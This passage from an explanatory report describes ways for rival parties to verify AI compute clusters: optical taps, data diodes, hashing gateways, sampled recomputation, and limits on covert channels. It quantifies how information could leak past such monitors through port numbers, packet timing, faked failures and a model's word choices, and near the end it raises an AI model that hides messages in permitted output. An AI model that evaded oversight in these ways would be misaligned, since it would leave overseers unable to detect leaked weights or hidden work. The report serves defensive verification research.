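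Export controls could stop engineers from the two countries working together even on a modest chip. American rules generally exempt publicly available technology, so publishing a design would cause less legal trouble than sharing it privately. Factories and tools are harder to share. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has been on the American Entity List since 2020, and in May 2025 Washington restricted sales of chip-design software to China for several weeks.

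Each side could avoid some of these rules by making the same public design in its own factories, using older processes that the strictest controls do not cover. The two versions would have different layouts because each foundry has its own cells. Inspectors could still check that the processors gave the same answers, but they could not use microscope pictures of one to find a trojan in the other.

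## Recording a cluster's traffic without a commonly trusted processor

A guarantee processor is useful only if both rivals trust it. In his working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya advises researchers to put much less effort into such chips. He proposes that each side make its own monitoring devices and rely only on those. The devices would record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, and the two sides would share only parts simple enough for both to inspect.

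### The case against a shared chip

Cankaya first argues that it is hard to prove a chip contains nothing hidden. His example is the dopant trojan, which he describes as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Sugawara and colleagues' pictures showed that this overstates the problem, though checking a modern processor this way would be costly. Cankaya also notes that arms controllers have worked on warhead instruments for three decades without agreeing on anything beyond very simple electronics.

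A trustworthy main processor would not be enough either, because a device that reads a fast optical cable also needs a sophisticated signal-processing chip to turn light into bits. Securing the supply of such chips takes years even when only one state has to trust them, but Cankaya wants a system that operators can add to existing clusters within weeks or months. It should cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

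He therefore adopts a strict rule that each party should distrust any processor its own country did not make and assemble, even after inspecting it. The rule makes most sense for accelerators. It is harder to justify for a small chip made on an old process, because inspectors can image such a chip in full.

### Glass and one-way links

The shared parts control where signals go. An optical splitter copies the signal in one fibre into two. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer melts the glass cores of two fibres together so that some of the light crosses over. The splitter has no power supply, memory or logic, so an inspector with a microscope only has to confirm that it is fused glass, rather than work out what billions of transistors do, as they would with a processor.

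A data diode lets signals pass in one direction only. Optical isolators do this for light of a particular wavelength. As a further precaution, Cankaya suggests leaving the laser out of the receiving end and the light detector out of the sending end. Splitters on both sides of the diode would reveal any light travelling the wrong way.

Technicians could swap in a spare whenever inspectors wanted to take one of these parts to a laboratory. The parts are cheap and simple enough for random selection to work well.

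Splitters weaken the signal because the light they divert for the copy no longer reaches its original destination. Engineers do not yet know whether enough light would remain on the fastest cables inside a cluster. Amodo is studying this.

### Following one answer through the system

Cankaya considers a cluster that one party, the prover, owns and another, the verifier, checks. His example is a finished model answering a user's question:

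1. The question arrives on the cluster's outside cable, and the answer leaves on it, mixed in with file transfers and engineers' commands. A recording device called a network tap, which the verifier supplies, receives all of this traffic.
2. The tap computes a hash for each group of data packets and sends out only the hashes. It has fixed circuits and runs no software, which gives hackers little to attack. It doesn't send the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Each side notes when the hashes arrive.
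3. The hashes pass through a forwarding device that belongs to the prover. The device turns the light into an electrical signal and back again, and sends the hashes on in batches or at random times. This removes anything that the tap might have hidden in the light or the timing. A splitter returns a copy to the tap, which checks that the prover has not changed the hashes.
4. Another splitter gives the prover the tap's output. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, and if they match, it knows that the tap sent nothing else.
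5. The prover stores the traffic and lists which hashes belong to which files and answers.
6. At any later date, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice through a data diode into a sealed room in the prover's building.
7. The prover supplies the original data behind those hashes. Splitters feed it to separate computers in the room, including one that the prover trusts and one that the verifier trusts.
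8. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, runs the model again to see whether it gives the recorded answer, and looks for anything that the agreement forbids.
9. The computers compare their verdicts. The result leaves the room only if they agree, and both sides receive a copy.

Cankaya recommends adding a third computer that an outside party trusts. The computers should use different parts and code, so that one flaw does not affect them all. If they find nothing wrong, they might release only the list of hashes they checked, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message.

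Rerunning the model takes a fast accelerator, which the verifier may have no reason to trust. A small trusted device therefore sends the accelerator the input but not the recorded output, so that a compromised accelerator cannot copy it. The trusted device then compares the accelerator's output with the recorded one.

If the prover cannot produce data that matches a hash, it fails the check outright. If an answer comes out differently the second time, the mismatch leads to an investigation, because a fault may be the cause. If the computers disagree, nothing leaves the room. A dishonest verifier could cause disagreements on purpose and leak one bit of information each time, so the parties would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

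### The gateway and its leaks

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies the recording device in more detail. The device is a gateway between a data centre and the outside world, usually placed just inside the equipment that decrypts incoming traffic. It hashes the contents of packets and removes messages hidden in how the packets are labelled and timed.

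Every connection has a port number, for example, which the sender can often choose freely. A sender who picked either 5000 or 5001 could pass on one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The gateway replaces these numbers with random ones and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place. A device from each side commits to a value before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two values to produce the random numbers, so neither side can steer the result. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.

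Cankaya and colleagues base their cost estimate on 100,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. If the cluster sent every token in its own 200-byte message, it would send out 40 gigabytes a second. The prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. The hashes would take another 200 petabytes. Sending several tokens in each message would sharply reduce the storage needed for both messages and hashes.

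Hashing that much traffic would use about an eighth of a reprogrammable chip that sells for about $4,000. But AMD makes that chip, so under the rule about domestic chips a Chinese party would need a Chinese equivalent.

Hashes can also reveal the contents of the traffic. A verifier can't reverse a hash but can guess the contents and check whether the hash matches. If each hash covers one token, guessing is trivial because there are only about 200,000 possible tokens. A single specialised chip could compute about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to find any sensible sequence of fewer than seven tokens. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets at a time.

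The gateway would still leave some ways to leak information:

| Where the data could hide | Estimated leak | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's choice of words | 40 million bits a second from 200,000 GPUs | Repeat the computation exactly |
| The number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 19 bits per window | Fix the number and order of packets |
| Answers that break off because of faked failures | About 1,000 bits a day | Look for unusual failure rates; add fake failures |

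Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a thief could leak 40 million bits a second by hiding stolen weights in a model's answers, even if a verifier checks those answers. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would get out in under three days. The estimate builds on *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), which studied this kind of theft. A model uses random numbers to choose its words, so a verifier that knows the seed that generated them can repeat the choices and predict an honest answer almost completely. Small rounding differences still give a thief some freedom, which Cankaya and colleagues put at about 0.1 bits per token. Without the check, a token could carry about 17 bits. The estimate also assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the thief controls every answer.

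Nobody has reported building the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. There is better evidence for the separate parts. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a commercial network switch to remove hidden messages at 100 billion bits a second, and the German stock exchange uses 60 network devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. However, those systems serve an owner who trusts them. Nobody has tested two hostile parties' devices on the same cable, and Cankaya and colleagues call for security specialists to attack the design.

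### Measuring what a computation does not explain

*Fingerprinting* needs a later stage to check whether the recorded traffic came from declared work. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, covers that stage. The verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The part that the computation fails to predict sets an upper limit on how much hidden information the output could contain.

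If the repeated computation assigns probability p to the token that the cluster actually sent, that token carries −log₂ p bits of unexplained information, by the standard measure in information theory. A token with a probability of 93 per cent carries about 0.1 bits, and one with a probability of one in 152,000 carries about 17. The sum over many sampled tokens estimates the most that the cluster could be leaking, even if the repetition isn't exact.

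The design also differs from the gateway by recording encrypted traffic. All traffic from the prover's machines passes through an interlock that the verifier supplies, but the interlock commits to the traffic in encrypted form, so it does not need to handle readable data. The parties could check the work by repeating it in an enclosure that either of them controls or by using a zero-knowledge proof. The proposal includes only a plan for a prototype.

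Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback until they need less computation. In the system he cites, an A100 GPU took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-weight model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. With 100 such GPUs, a verifier could check about 11,000 answers a day from a fleet of 200,000. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of answers broke the rules. That might deter large-scale misuse, but the test would probably miss a leak that took only a few messages.

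### When both sides supervise the cluster

These designs are for a cluster whose owner might run undeclared work. In a joint run, the counterpart would mostly worry about the supplier's chips instead. Both sides could tap the cables, and each would need to check the other's taps.

The outside cable is easier to monitor during training, because the cluster sends no replies to customers that could leak data through their choice of words. The parties could load the data at the start and then allow only an agreed list of messages, such as progress reports. These messages could still leak data. If the cluster reported 1,000 readings a minute, each ending in ten bits that nobody could recompute, those bits could carry out a 256-bit encryption key in about a second and a half. The parties would have to round the readings, or send only numbers that both sides could recompute.

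Outside taps would catch some of the supplier's possible attacks and miss others:

| What happens | What outside taps would do | What else the parties would need |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware sends data over the network | Record it, so that a check could expose it | A way to recompute everything that should leave |
| Firmware hides data in the timing of messages | Remove most of it, if the gateway resends messages on a schedule | Limits on opening and closing connections |
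| A chip hides data in a checkpoint's last digits | Record it without recognising it | Exact repetition of the step |
| A chip signals by radio or through the power line | Miss it | Shielding, filters and jammers |
| Someone sends a shutdown command over the network | Record it; a gateway could block it | An agreed list of incoming messages |
| A chip stops on a set date | Miss it | Replacement chips without the same trojan |
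| A chip alters the weights or gradients | Miss it | Repeated computation |

The gateway in *Fingerprinting* does not limit messages hidden in incoming traffic, because customers' questions can contain almost anything. A joint run could restrict incoming traffic more tightly, since both sides would know the data in advance. A pattern in the agreed data could still trigger a trojan.

Cankaya suggests letting the verifier repeat work on the same kind of untrusted accelerator, as long as that accelerator has no access to the recorded answer. That stops it from faking a match, but the approach would not work in a joint run because two chips with the same trojan could still give the same wrong gradient. The counterpart would have to repeat the work on its own country's chips.

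Outside taps would also miss extra work that sends no data out of the building. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on hidden work from a cluster's power use, but leaves open whether such readings would work against a determined cheat. An owner could also overstate how much computing its declared work needs. Baker and colleagues think the hardest trick to detect would be declaring code that contains useless calculations and then skipping them. In a joint run, both sides would have written the code, so such padding would be easier to spot.

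### Taps inside the cluster

To help detect false gradients, the parties would need to tap the cables between groups of accelerators. A splitter gives the tap the same light that the other accelerators receive, so firmware cannot send one gradient and record another. The tap's hash would also commit the supplier to that gradient before the counterpart chose which steps to repeat, without relying on the supplier's firmware. An altered chip could still receive correct gradients and update its own weights wrongly, and the error would appear on the cables only when the chip next sent something that depended on those weights.

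In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts the cost of outside taps at less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of a data centre, and that of inside taps at 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For $3 billion of accelerators, not counting the building and other equipment, that is less than $300,000 for outside taps and $6 million to $45 million for inside taps.

Taps inside the cluster probably could not record all of its traffic. If 1,000 groups each sent a gradient for a trillion weights at two bytes per weight, one training step would produce two petabytes of traffic, and 100,000 steps would produce 200,000 petabytes. Cankaya proposes recording random samples instead.

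Accelerators within a rack often communicate over copper wires, which splitters cannot copy. Tapping copper would require either changing the maker's switches, which would mean relying on the supplier, or adding a device that reads and resends the signal, which would add about 60 nanoseconds or more at each step. Cankaya expects manufacturing to be at least a year away. Until someone solves this, the counterpart could check only the traffic leaving each rack.

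After the run, the parties could use a related technique to wipe the accelerators' memory before inspectors dissected any chips. The verifier fills the memory with random data and asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A chip that has kept old data has no room for all the new data and must fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere, which takes one or two millionths of a second, around ten times as long as reading local memory. Cankaya estimates that wiping a group of servers this way would take tens of minutes, and wiping their solid-state drives would take hours. However, nobody has yet shown that a network timing test can tell one server's memory from another's, and a supplier might have built in undeclared memory.

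### Guarding the building

This assumes that the taps cover every path by which data can leave the cluster, but data could also leak through radio signals, sound, heat and power lines. Cankaya thinks holding such leaks below about a thousand bits a second is more realistic than eliminating them, and he recommends jamming radio signals and filtering power lines. The shielded rooms now used for government secrets are too expensive and slow to build for whole data centres.

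That limit would stop an owner from getting much useful output from a hidden workload, but it is too high for a shared cluster that holds secrets, because an encryption key could still leak in under a second. Cankaya says even a few bits could matter for the sealed room where the computers check samples. That room might hold only three racks, while a shared cluster could fill a large building.

The parties could keep the keys to stored checkpoints off the accelerators by using a separate device, checked by both sides, to encrypt each checkpoint as it leaves. A trojan would then have to leak the weights themselves, which would take centuries at that speed. Test questions and other short secrets would remain at risk.

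Guards and inspectors also have to install the taps, power them and protect their cables. Cankaya lists all three as unsolved problems, along with how to raise an alarm when the outputs of two sides' devices differ. An attacker could practise secretly on a copy of the whole system and use only the attacks that worked.

### Objections to the working paper

One reader of Cankaya's online draft objected that the system cannot work without a trusted way to track chips, because a government could build a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this was very important, but treated it as a separate problem whose solution is more political than technical. An undeclared site could not interfere with a shared run, but a supplier could use stolen weights or train a better model there in private.

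Another reader asked whether the design would rule out training across several data centres, since nobody could be sure where the traffic between them went. The reader suggested requiring hashes of the data leaving one site to match hashes of the data arriving at the other. He replied that the parties could treat each site as a separate unit and sample the cables between them at random. But he called it a tricky case and expected very large clusters to make such training unnecessary. Two rivals might want a site in each country for political reasons, so that neither could seize the whole cluster. They would then send gradients over long cables that they could not easily guard.

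False alarms drew the sharpest criticism. Cankaya proposes using AI programs to judge whether recorded work broke the rules, and expects them to screen millions of items a day. If such a program wrongly flagged one item in 10,000, a million checks a day would produce 100 false alarms. A reader argued that a cheat could hide among these until the verifier learned to ignore alarms. The working paper acknowledges that faults give cheats an excuse and says the parties must agree on an investigation procedure, but it does not supply one. A joint run would need fewer such judgements, because most checks would compare numbers with an agreed program. The remaining alarms would come mainly from faulty chips and software errors, which are hard to tell from sabotage.

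Another objection was that the design addresses only cheating by humans. Deterrence works only if the adversary fears exposure, and an AI model pursuing its own aims might not. Such a model could hide messages in permitted output, and the hashes would still match. A shared run would have this problem regardless of who made the chips.

Readers also worried about the burden of exact repetition. One pointed out that every library, compiler and data-processing program has to behave identically each time, and that any update might break this. Honest users would bear the same burden as cheats and might move their work to machines that nobody monitors. He replied that most software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, as he had found in tests described in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026). The reader accepted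 this for finished models but not for training. He had himself suggested starting with finished models and auditing newly trained ones afterwards until methods for checking training were ready.

That would come too late for a shared run, because training is the part that needs checking. Freezing the run's software would at least stop updates from breaking the repetition.
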